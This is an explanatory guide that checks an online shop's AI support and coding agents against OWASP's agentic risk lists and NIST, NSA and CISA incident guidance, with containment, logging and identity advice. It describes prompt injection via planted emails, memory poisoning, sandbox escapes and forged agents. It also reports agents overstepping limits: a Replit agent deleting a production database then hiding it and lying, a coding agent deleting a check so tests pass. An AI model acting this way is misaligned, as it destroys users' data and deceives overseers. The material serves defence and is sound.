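Some limits should stop the agent without human confirmation. The SANS-AWS guidance calls these "circuit breakers" and argues that a warning is not enough, because an agent won't necessarily stop to reconsider as a person might. A person should still be able to stop the agent when no automatic rule has fired, such as when a customer calls to report a refund to the wrong account. The shop should leave the decision to restart the agent to a person, because a delay usually does less harm than resuming an attack.

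### Containing the agent and restarting it

Suppose the support agent uses its decoy credential at night. The shop could respond in this order, with software performing the first four steps:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials and end its open sessions.
2. Block its outgoing traffic at the gateway.
3. Disable its tools by having the policy engine refuse every call, and suspend its scheduled jobs.
4. Isolate its server from the shop's other systems, but keep the server and its data.
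5. Preserve the evidence, including its memory, files, settings, scheduled jobs and logs.
6. Remove poisoned memory, unauthorised jobs and any other changes that could let the attack resume.
7. Test the controls.
8. Restart the agent with new credentials.

The SANS-AWS guidance recommends containing the agent at four layers at once: credentials and sessions, outgoing traffic, tools, and data. If one layer fails, the others can still limit the damage. For example, a service might accept an access token until it expires, even though the shop has revoked it. The guidance also recommends recording more detail once containment begins.

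To revoke an agent's credentials, a company has to know where they all are. At a NIST workshop, AWS (2026) warned that AI systems create service accounts, keys and other credentials that never appear in the inventories that incident responders use. Responders then can't tell which systems are at risk, how to revoke access or what work will stop when they do. The company's inventory should therefore record who can revoke each credential and what depends on it.

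Outside companies issue some credentials, which adds another delay in cancelling them. Lebanon24 describes a leak at the coding service OpenCode that exposed some customers' keys for AI providers. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder who had to request this might not know about the leak.

Stopping an agent quickly can conflict with older advice on intrusions. Security Magazine summarises a joint government advisory that warns against acting too early, because the attacker may notice and change tactics. But when an agent can pay out money, the shop has little time to watch it. The shop can stop the agent promptly and still preserve evidence if the agent's logs are already stored elsewhere. Automatic deletion of finished sandboxes also needs to be off during an incident, because isolating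 the coding agent could otherwise destroy files that investigators need.

Clearing an agent's memory takes more than deleting the most recent note. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested attacks that save instructions in an agent's memory or skills. It separately counted runs where the agent saved something but the attack did not succeed in the same session. A search limited to the day of the alert may therefore miss the cause.

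Suppose an email on Monday leads the support agent to save a false refund rule, and the agent first follows it on Friday. Restoring Thursday's copy of the memory would bring the rule back. The shop has to find the email in its input records and restore a copy from before the email arrived. Staff should then re-enter legitimate changes made since then. They also need to check whether the agent passed the rule to other agents, for instance through the staff chat.

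The October guidance that National Law Review describes suggests replaying an incident to confirm that the improved controls would have caught it. To do this, the shop could send the original email to a copy of the agent that can't make real payments. It should then try variations, because a rule that blocks only the original wording would be easy to evade. It should also run ordinary requests to check that the repairs haven't blocked legitimate refunds.

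If nobody instructed the agent to take the action, the shop needs a different repair, because restoring the agent's memory could leave it just as likely to do the same thing again. The shop would need to remove the permission that allowed the action or block the route the agent used. It should then restart the agent with tighter limits and relax them only after staff have reviewed its work.

### How long to keep the logs

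Some incidents become known months after they happen. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, describes two such delays that year. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had submitted a false tip to police, and Australia waited 84 days to be notified of a breach by an OpenAI agent.

A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the false tip 42 days before anyone found the tip. Keeping logs for 90 days would have left 18 days to investigate before the record was deleted, and only six after the notification to Australia. The owner of an affected website has the same problem, because it may need its own logs to find out what the agent did. Parnes therefore recommends long retention and baselines in the systems that agents act on, as well as records that agents cannot reach.

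The joint government advisory recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each record of a tool call is 2 kilobytes, 200,000 calls a day add up to about 146 gigabytes a year.

Privacy is harder to manage because full records of an agent's inputs contain customers' emails and personal details. The shop could keep each email's identifier, origin and resulting tool calls for a year, and delete the full text sooner unless an investigation needs it. However, if the shop deleted the text after 30 days and discovered a fraudulent refund on day 72, it could identify the email that caused the refund but could no longer read the instructions inside.

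## Checking the deployment against OWASP's guidance

The online shop has set its permissions, network rules, monitors and logs one at a time, so it could have overlooked a whole kind of attack. OWASP's lists can help find such gaps. They rank and describe risks and suggest mitigations, but they are not standards that a deployment can pass or fail.

### How OWASP makes its lists

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies with contributing. Volunteers commented on a public draft, and a board of outside experts reviewed it. The board included members from NIST, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, Cisco and Britain's national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and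 Del Rosario).

The list has so many contributors that it is unlikely to omit a risk practitioners already know about. But their agreement can't show how common or damaging each risk is, and several of them sell security products for agents. A NIST employee's seat on the board also doesn't make the list a NIST requirement.

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says plainly that neither OWASP's agentic list nor its older list for language models is a compliance framework. OWASP blurs this a little by offering "recognition, certification" to organisations that join its Adoption Challenge, a programme for putting the agentic list into practice. The launch announcement sets no pass mark, so a supplier that shows the shop such a certificate should explain what was tested.

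### The ten entries

| Entry | What goes wrong | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text redirects the agent towards an attacker's aims | EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft Copilot leak data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way | Destructive output from Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acquires or passes on authority it shouldn't have | A GitHub token that leaks from one agent to another |
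| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tampered tool, model or add-on changes the agent's behaviour | An exploit of a GitHub connector |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT running commands it found on a web page |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory steers later work | An attack on Gemini's long-term memory |
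| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake agent that other agents accept as real |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A false alarm that leads security agents to shut down a network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds convincing | A fraudulent payment that the agent describes as checked |
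| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | A Replit agent that deleted a production database |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are not theoretical, but in their announcement they name a case for only six of the ten. The examples for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09 are scenarios from a January 2026 slide deck by Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work on the list. Some documents still use draft names, such as "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01, so referring to the risks by number is safer.

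### Least agency

The agentic list also introduced the principle of least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security company, adds that OWASP particularly wants to avoid autonomy where it brings no benefit.

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, and least agency limits how far it can go with that access before someone else has to agree. Suppose the shop ran two copies of its support agent with identical permissions, including the same tools, credentials and maximum refund of $500. The first pays every refund itself, while the second pays up to $100 and holds anything larger for an employee. If both stop after ten refunds in an hour, the first could pay out $5,000 in that hour without anyone's agreement, while the second could pay out only $1,000.

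OpenAI calls this quantity the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The decision has to be independent because a second agent that reads the same malicious email might also be fooled by it.

The deployment could also reduce the model's agency without requiring employee approval. Every refund starts with an order lookup, so the harness could run the lookup itself and give the model the result. That would leave one fewer decision for a planted instruction to influence.

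People often confuse least agency with least privilege. WorkOS, which sells login software, illustrates least agency with a support agent that holds credentials to delete a database, but least privilege alone would rule out those credentials. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes least agency as granting the narrowest capability that completes the task, which is also close to least privilege. A reviewer who finds "least agency" in a supplier's document should therefore check whether it refers to access, autonomy or both.

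Zenity, an agent security company, proposes measuring the gap between the access an agent has and the access it can use autonomously. If the support agent has permission for four operations and needs approval for one of them, it can perform three-quarters of them alone. This number is easy to track, but reading an order counts as much as paying a refund. A more informative measure for the shop is how much money the agent can pay out unsupervised.

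### Evidence for the seven entries that bear on remote control

Sotiropoulos's slides mostly recommend controls that the shop has already considered. The shop still has to show that these controls work, and a log of a failed attempt is better evidence of that than a screenshot of a setting.

The slides illustrate goal hijack (ASI01) with a variant of EchoLeak. An attacker emails hidden instructions to an employee, who later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Copilot then sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker without the employee clicking a link. The suggested mitigations include screening inputs and digitally signing the agent's goal so that software can detect changes to it. Screening can fail against an attacker who adapts, and the signature stays valid even when the model stops following the goal. The shop should therefore plant instructions in every kind of content the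 agent reads, vary them after each failure, and record whether any harmful action went through. The control has worked if the policy engine blocks the action, even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

In the memory poisoning example (ASI06), text an attacker planted in Gemini's memory was still affecting its behaviour weeks later. Sotiropoulos warns that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining, which moves the risks of training from a controlled process into daily operation. The slides recommend isolating and encrypting memory, and validating text before the agent stores it. Encryption does little against this attack, because the agent saves the poisoned note itself and can decrypt it later. More convincing evidence that a deployment is protected against memory poisoning would be a log of every note's source, a test in which a planted note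 fails to reach the next session, and a successful restoration of an earlier copy of the memory.

An agent can misuse tools it is allowed to use (ASI02). In one scenario, a tool accepts loosely worded requests to clear out old items and summarise the result. An attacker gets the agent to treat current records as old, and it deletes them and emails the data out. The slides recommend strict tool scopes and approval of each action. People readily approve repeated prompts, so approving each action would probably fail at the shop, and the design of the tools matters more. A deletion tool that accepts only record numbers and an exact date leaves the model less to interpret. The shop can test calls just beyond each limit, such as an automatic refund of $100.01. It should also test a harmful sequence in which the rules allow each step.

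For identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a weaker agent during a handoff. An attacker then gets the weaker agent to make private code public. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists related patterns, including a manager agent that passes its full access to a worker agent with a narrow task, and credentials that stay in memory and are misused in a later session. The slides' remedy is to tie each token to one workflow and keep checking that the agent may still use it. An auditor can test this by using one support ticket's token on another ticket and seeing whether the customer system rejects it.

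The case for unexpected code execution (ASI05) came from the security firm Positive Security and involves Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent. Auto-GPT followed instructions on a web page to download and run a script. The commands then exploited faulty settings to escape the container and run on the host computer. Because a sandbox can fail this way, the shop has to test its own sandbox as configured. The coding agent's test program should be unable to open a file outside the project folder or reach a forbidden address.

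Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) lets an attacker register a fake agent by copying a real one's description, and other agents then send it privileged instructions. The slides recommend signing messages and having agents prove their identities to each other. An auditor can send an unsigned message, an altered one and a repeat of an old one, all of which the receiving software should reject. If the shop adds its finance agent, the auditor should also test a request from the support agent to pay a supplier. The finance agent's policy engine should refuse the request even though it is properly signed.

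The Replit agent, OWASP's example of a rogue agent (ASI10), invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur using the agent, said it then hid the deletion and lied about it. Sotiropoulos recommends watching for behavioural drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and treating anomalies like insider threats. The shop can show that it is prepared by running a drill in which staff stop the agent within a set time, and by comparing the agent's reports with the receiving systems' logs.

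### Checking the support agent

Suppose the shop has adopted the refund limits, the list of approved destinations and the monitor, but hasn't yet replaced the agent's 90-day key or restricted its memory.

| Entry | Where the agent is exposed | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Any customer email may contain instructions | Planted emails lead to no action outside the rules | Met, although the model sometimes obeys them |
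| ASI02 | Refunds and staff-chat posts | The shop's systems hold a $100.01 refund and block the eleventh refund in an hour | Met |
| ASI03 | One key opens every customer's record | A credential from one ticket fails on another | Not met until each ticket has its own credential |
| ASI05 | No tool for running code | The tool list, and a check that no other program runs what the agent writes | Does not apply at present |
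| ASI06 | An email could leave a false refund rule in memory | A planted note fails to reach the next ticket | Not met |
| ASI07 | The staff chat, if another agent reads it | A list of everyone and everything that reads the channel | Met while only employees read it |
| ASI10 | Refunds or posts that nobody asked for | A timed stop, and payment logs that match the agent's reports | Partly met, because staff have tested the stop only in office hours |

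The shop can easily close the memory gap by switching off the agent's memory, since one broken kettle has little to do with the next. Replacing the key takes more work. Until then, the harness, instead of the agent, should at least select the customer record.

For a single agent that a company builds in-house, Sotiropoulos's slides focus on the same entries, but with ASI09, the exploitation of human trust, in place of ASI07. The shop should also check ASI09, because employees act on the agent's chat posts and approve its larger refunds.

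### The 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP's older list covers every application built on a language model, including those that only produce text. In the current edition, published in August, OWASP (2026) moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third. Excessive Agency means giving a model more permission, autonomy or functionality than it needs. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure remain first and second.

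Previous editions of OWASP's guidance relied on practitioners' judgement. For this edition, contributors also tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents, according to a September announcement (OWASP, 2026). Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. He concludes that companies should limit what a fooled agent can reach before it acts.

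The incident data makes this ranking better grounded than earlier ones, but it includes only harm that somebody noticed. It may miss an agent that leaks a few customer records, which is harder to notice than one that deletes a database. A low rank can also mislead a particular company. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists improper output handling last, down from fifth in 2025. Improper output handling means that other software acts on a model's output without checking it, and it caused many of the coding agents' sandbox escapes described earlier. The shop's coding agent needs its output checked even though this risk ranks last.

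### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS), which its creators donated to OWASP in 2026, is meant to specify how a harness should request a decision from outside software, which neither list does. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose "hooks" (points where other software can intervene) and how safety policies apply through them. A company could then use one set of rules with several harnesses.

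The proposed text for version 0.1.0, *Agent Control Standard*, puts these decisions in the hands of a separate program called a guardian. For a refund, it would work roughly like this:

1. The harness and the guardian agree on which events the harness will report and which optional features both support.
2. The harness reports that a session has started and that an email triggered it.
3. When the model produces a refund call, the harness sends the call to the guardian with a unique identifier and a timestamp. The guardian must reject any repeat of an old request.
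4. The guardian answers with one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.
5. The harness reports the result, the agent's response and the end of the session.

The software keeps a record throughout the session, and each entry builds on a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entries before it. If someone alters an earlier entry, the later hashes no longer match.

These functions belong to a core that every conforming system must implement, but the core has two gaps. First, it only recommends hooks for saving to memory and starting sub-agents, so a product could conform without ever showing the guardian the note that corrupts next week's refunds. Second, the core requires the chain to cover only the details of each step, not the content of the request, so someone might change a refund's amount in the record without breaking the chain. An optional audit profile closes the second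 gap, and other profiles track where data came from or list the agent's models, tools and memory stores. A buyer should ask which hooks and profiles a product supports, because a product that claims conformance might implement only the core.

The standard is still at an early stage. A copy of the project's repository, also titled *Agent Control Standard*, labels version 0.1 a public preview and schedules a sample guardian for version 1. Business Wire reports that the project is open source and that no single company controls it, although two people from Zenity, Bargury and Rock Lambros, were coordinating it at the time. Microsoft has its own Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, so a supplier advertising support for "ACS" could mean either.

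Even with a finished standard, the shop would have to write its own policy. The guardian can enforce a $100 limit, but someone has to choose that amount. The guardian also needs the same protection from tampering as any other monitor.

### Where the lists fall short

The entries overlap. The Monday email that plants a false refund rule for Friday is a goal hijack, a case of memory poisoning and a misuse of tools, so counting findings by entry could count one weakness three times. Galileo's *OWASP ASI01* has to explain where goal hijack ends and memory poisoning begins, and PointGuard AI traces ASI03 to Excessive Agency on the other list.

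OWASP's contributors deal with the overlap mainly through mappings. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, called aligning the two lists "key" when the agentic one appeared. In September 2026, OWASP released a crosswalk that connects its guidance to other frameworks. Mappings help readers find related entries but don't prevent double counting. The shop would do better to record each finding under the control that failed and note the relevant entries beside it.

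ASI10 has the opposite problem, because it groups hijacked agents with agents that take actions no one told them to take, and the two need different fixes. The slides apply it to agents that are "misaligned or compromised", and the Replit example involved no attacker.

Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and monitoring for drift but doesn't specify a rate or how much drift should raise an alert. This is defensible because a limit of ten refunds an hour might suit a small shop but would be far too low for a national retailer. Leaving out how many attempts a hijacking test should include is harder to defend, because tests with five and 500 attempts can produce opposite results for the same agent.

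Others have started to fill the gap. LatticeFlow has divided the agentic list into 41 controls, with tests that a deployment can pass or fail, though these are one company's interpretation. OWASP has a project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, which Bargury co-leads, and has mapped the agentic list to it. The slides also rate eight kinds of deployment by the complexity of their risks, but these ratings don't replace checking what a particular agent can reach. For example, coding tools are rated low to medium, below a company's in-house agent, even though the shop's coding agent could do more damage than its other two agents combined.

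Vendors use the list to present their products. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* matches the entries to the company's software, and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* does something similar for its agent builder. These guides can help a buyer find the right settings, but the buyer still needs test results from its own deployment.

Neither list has an entry for command and control, which is the most serious omission for an organisation worried about remote control. ASI01 covers instructions coming in, ASI06 covers instructions that persist, and ASI02 covers data going out through permitted tools. The shop could check all three and never ask whether the same outsider can keep sending instructions and collecting results. MITRE's ATLAS includes command and control as a tactic, its term for a category of techniques, and the 2026 language-model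 list includes a mapping to ATLAS, so a careful reader could find it indirectly. It would be simpler to add a row to the table for each agent, recording who outside the company can write to it, what could carry results back to them, and which employee can cut both connections.

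## Checking the deployment against NIST and allied government guidance

OWASP's lists describe what can go wrong with an agent, while government guidance deals more with the controls and procedures a company should have. A government customer or an insurer may ask whether the online shop follows that guidance, but much of what NIST has announced for agents is still a draft or a plan.

| Document or project | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Use to a company that runs agents |
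|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls | Release 5.2.0 | Final | Apply its general controls to agents |
| SP 800-61 Revision 3, on incident response | April 3, 2025 | Final; NIST plans an update but has set no deadline | Respond to hijackings and other attacks |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from five countries | May 1, 2026 | Published | Decide where to start using agents |
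| Logging Reference Architecture, from the US cyber security agency CISA | August 2026 | Published | Check whether logs would be usable after an incident |
| Ten key practices for incidents caused by agents | October 16, 2026 | Published and voluntary | Borrow what fits, mainly for the most capable agents |
| Ten tenets for agent identity | October 27, 2026 | Blog post; a full practice guide is to follow | Review agents' accounts and credentials |
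| Concept paper on agent identity | February 5, 2026 | Draft | See which standards NIST is considering |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | December 2025 | Preliminary draft, with a workshop in January 2026 | Background |
| Control overlays for agents | Concept paper of August 14, 2025 | Proposed, with no draft | None yet |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Early 2026 | Programme for developing standards | None yet |
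| Report on an AI incident workshop (IR 8621) | Late 2026 | Published | See what NIST plans to write |

### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the order covers official communications and non-statutory documents. CAISI, the NIST centre that helped analyse the public hijacking contest, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. COSAiS, NIST's project on security controls for AI, is now COSIS. NIST has left its earlier publications unchanged, so a full search for guidance requires both the old and new names.

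NIST's new term "SI agent" covers any generative model, at any level of capability, with software that lets it take a range of actions towards a goal. This includes the shop's support agent. The abbreviation can be confusing because the "SI" in SI-4, an older NIST control for monitoring, stands for "system and information integrity".

### Who the ten key practices are for

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but it says the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face in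 July fit that description.

The support agent does the same few jobs every day, with its developer's normal safeguards. The coding agent is closer to the kind of system the guidance is meant for because it can work for hours without anyone watching, so the shop should check it first.

| Stage | Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit access; use temporary infrastructure; send traffic through a monitored gateway; build a fast way to stop agents |
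| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Agree how to score severity; hold drills; accept reports from outsiders; bring in independent auditors; have senior leaders accept the risk before work starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's limits; watch the model, harness, host computer and network; plant decoys |
| Detect | 4. Protection of monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; test the monitors with simulated attacks |
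| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve models, environments, logs and refused tool calls; have people verify the main facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agent automatically; pause similar ones; revoke credentials; rebuild compromised systems |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Rebuild from verified copies; test every control; replay the incident; record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited; share timelines and transcripts |
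| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The shop already does much of this, but several details are new. Practice 1 tells operators to write the task's scope and limits into the agent's instructions, and to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so the agencies don't rely on written limits to hold. The written scope is still useful for reviewing what an agent did. If nobody told the coding agent to leave the payment settings alone, staff may struggle to decide whether changing them broke a rule.

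Under Practice 1, operators should also look for ways an agent could copy its model or run a model without monitoring. Copying is hardly a risk for the shop because its provider hosts the model, but the coding agent might send work to an outside chatbot that the shop doesn't monitor. The agencies advise using AI systems as attackers in tests only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

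According to National Law Review, Practice 4 is to treat an agent's output as possibly containing an attack on the monitor that reads it. A hijacked support agent could write text to attack the second model that reviews its suspicious tickets, so that model should have no tools and return only a verdict. Practice 5 is to cross-check evidence with models outside the family involved in the incident, presumably because related models may make the same mistakes.

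Practice 6 recommends pausing similar agents, which conflicts with keeping each stop as small as possible. Which matters more can depend on what caused the incident. If one malicious email hijacked one copy of the support agent, the shop can freeze that ticket and search the other copies' inbox for the same email. If the agent exceeded its task without prompting, pausing every copy is reasonable, because they all run the same model and could do the same.

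One part of Practice 7 applies only to companies that train models. When they recover from an incident, they should avoid reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, a developer that rewards a model for a clean monitoring record might teach it to hide its actions.

### What counts as a control incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

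An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates from an AI system. The two overlap when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative, as in July. But an agent can cause a control incident without attacking a computer, for example by making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders or moving machinery.

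| Event at the shop | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email leads the support agent to pay a stranger | Cybersecurity incident | An attacker directed the payment |
| The coding agent deletes the refund check because it makes a test fail | Control incident | Nobody asked for the deletion, and it removed a control |
| The coding agent tries to delete the check but lacks permission | Probably a near-miss | The control held, but the attempt exposed a risk |
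| The support agent misreads an email and refunds the wrong order | Unclear | The mistake may not be "significant", and it may have compromised no control |

The last case is unclear partly because NIST, NSA and CISA have left a severity scoring system for future work. Until they publish one, the shop has to set its own threshold, such as any payment above $100 that no one told the agent to make, or any change to a guardrail.

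### Why prompt injection counts as an instruction

Under a footnote to the definition, actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection, or from a backdoor that someone built into a model, count as instructed, even though the shop never told its agent to obey the attacker. The distinction is whether anyone directed the agent to depart from its task, and it matters because the two cases need different repairs.

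The footnote rules out injected instructions only as the *primary* cause of a control incident, so they can still contribute to one. Suppose a planted email asks for a refund and the agent, after the policy engine blocks it, looks for a way to disable the engine. Since the attacker asked only for the refund, it would be sensible to record both a hijacking and a control incident.

The definition also doesn't clearly cover instructions that come from neither the operator nor an adversary. Agents on OpenAI's internal package service followed notes that other agents had left there. Unless another agent can count as an adversarial source, those actions were uninstructed under the definition, even though the agents were following written requests.

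### When the cause is still unknown

At first, the shop may know only that the support agent has paid out $900. It should contain the agent immediately, because the first steps, such as revoking credentials and blocking traffic, are the same whatever the cause. It should also open the case as a possible cybersecurity incident, because the US statutory definition covers harm to systems or information and violations of security policy, regardless of who instructed the software. Staff might miss a legal reporting deadline while debating whether the agent acted on its own.

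Staff can then look for the cause in this order:

1. Preserve everything the agent read, including saved notes and files from weeks earlier.
2. Search that material for text that asks for the payment or changes the refund rules.
3. Replay the session on a copy of the agent that can't make real payments, both with and without any suspicious text.
4. Record the likely cause and how confident the investigators are.

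Finding a planted instruction doesn't prove that the agent followed it, and incomplete input records can miss one. The replay helps by testing whether the suspicious text changes what the agent does. Each version needs more than one run because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent made the payment in 15 of 20 runs with the suspicious text and in none of 20 without it, the text was probably the cause. Zero payments in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the agent might occasionally make the payment without the text.

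Until the shop knows the answer, it should make both repairs, cleaning the agent's memory and reducing the permission that allowed the payment.

### What the practices leave out

Parnes, a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells incident response for cloud systems, criticised the practices on December 3, 2026. Parnes objects that they neglect the organisations whose systems agents break into, that the definition excludes prompt injection, and that Practice 3's guidance on what to monitor omits identity records, which show what each account or credential did.

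The first objection is partly right. The agencies wrote the document to help organisations that run agents prevent and respond to their own incidents, and it considers victims from the operator's side. Practice 2 calls for a channel through which outsiders can report an incident, and Practice 8 for notifying victims and sharing transcripts with their responders. But a victim can't use any of this until the operator notices the incident and gets in touch, which took 84 days in the Australian case. The practices don't cover how a website's owner can recognise an intruding agent or which logs to keep.

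Excluding prompt injection is easier to justify, because NIST's ordinary incident guidance already covers attacks. But the distinction does little to help a victim, who sees the same intrusion whether or not someone hijacked the agent.

The objection about identity records is the most useful to the shop. Under Practice 3, operators monitor four layers: the model, harness, host and network. Under Practice 6, they revoke every credential the agent accessed, which they can't do reliably without knowing which ones it used. Mitiga has a commercial interest in identity records, but the shop should still monitor its login service along with the four layers.

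### NIST's plans for incident response

NIST's current guide to incident response is SP 800-61 Revision 3. The project's web page, *Incident Response* (NIST, 2024), dates the final version to April 3, 2025, before most of the agent incidents described here. NIST is working on an update, which *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) says stems from the White House's AI Action Plan and its call to add AI to existing incident response doctrine. Raunak and Cihon, both NIST staff members, presented *AI Incident Management* at a workshop on May 14, 2026 that drew more than 400 participants.

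The workshop report, IR 8621, describes NIST's plans, none of which has a deadline. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A of SP 800-61 on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and may revise SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs.

Part A would presumably cover a hijacking of the support agent, and Part B an action the agent took without instruction. The October practices already cover uninstructed actions during training and evaluation. A company whose deployed agent oversteps without an attacker's involvement therefore has the least guidance written for its situation. Part B is the document most likely to fill that gap, but NIST may not write it.

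The workshop's findings are useful even without a finished guide. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants doubted whether isolating one computer would contain an agent with access to many connected services. They wanted containment to be based on the agent's permissions instead, as the shop's containment steps already are. At the workshop, AWS advised companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without stopping the business, and the consequences of doing nothing.

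Participants also called for contracts that say when a vendor must report an incident. The shop's contract with its model provider could set a deadline for reporting any incident involving the shop's data. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the provider detects the incident would have little effect if detection took months, so the contract should also say what the provider monitors.

### Agent identity

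NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, has made more progress on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing how existing standards could identify agents, authorise and delegate their access, log their actions and track where their data came from. The standards include OAuth and SPIFFE, which the shop could already use, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

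The paper is mostly a set of questions, including how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Ryan Galluzzo, one of its authors, later said that standards are normally much more mature when the NCCoE starts this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

The initial plan also excluded outside agents from untrusted sources. The paper's proposals would help the shop identify its own support agent, but not a customer's AI assistant that emails to request a refund. After receiving about 650 responses, the NCCoE decided to examine consumer uses too. The shop would still need its refund limits, because even a verified assistant could send a malicious email.

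NIST's *Back to the Future*, the project's first blog post, published in August, warns against habits the shop may recognise, such as giving agents an employee's login, running them under a local user account, relying on keys that last for months and asking people for approval too often. It adds that agents requesting more information may ask users for passwords.

The post also mentions two OAuth additions that could help the support agent. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request much narrower permission than an ordinary scope gives, such as permission for a $40 refund on one order. Neither would stop a hijacked agent from making a refund that its token permits.

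The second post, on October 27, set out ten design tenets. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise. The system should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and record the agent's actions where the agent can't alter them.

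By these standards, the support agent does well on approvals and on separating permissions from decisions, because a policy engine checks each refund. Its 90-day key doesn't meet the requirement for temporary access, just as it didn't under OWASP's list. NIST accepts that current standards and products don't fully meet every tenet, so the shop can't expect to buy a complete solution.

NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets and then publish a practice guide with working examples. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that the NCCoE outlined a software development demonstration in September, which would be closest to the shop's coding agent. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis, so a company that finds a tenet unworkable can still tell NIST.

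### Standards, profiles and overlays in development

CAISI, as it was then called, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support industry-led standards for secure agents that can work together. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the initiative to cover security controls, identity, communication between agents and testing, and notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence purchasing requirements and regulators' expectations. The shop may therefore first encounter the initiative's results in a customer's contract.

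The centre separately asked for advice on securing agents, with comments due by March 9. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in the responses that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guideline, is the right foundation but is incomplete for agents. Many of the organisations it names, including Okta and Cloudflare, sell identity or security products, but NIST also acknowledges similar gaps in its tenets.

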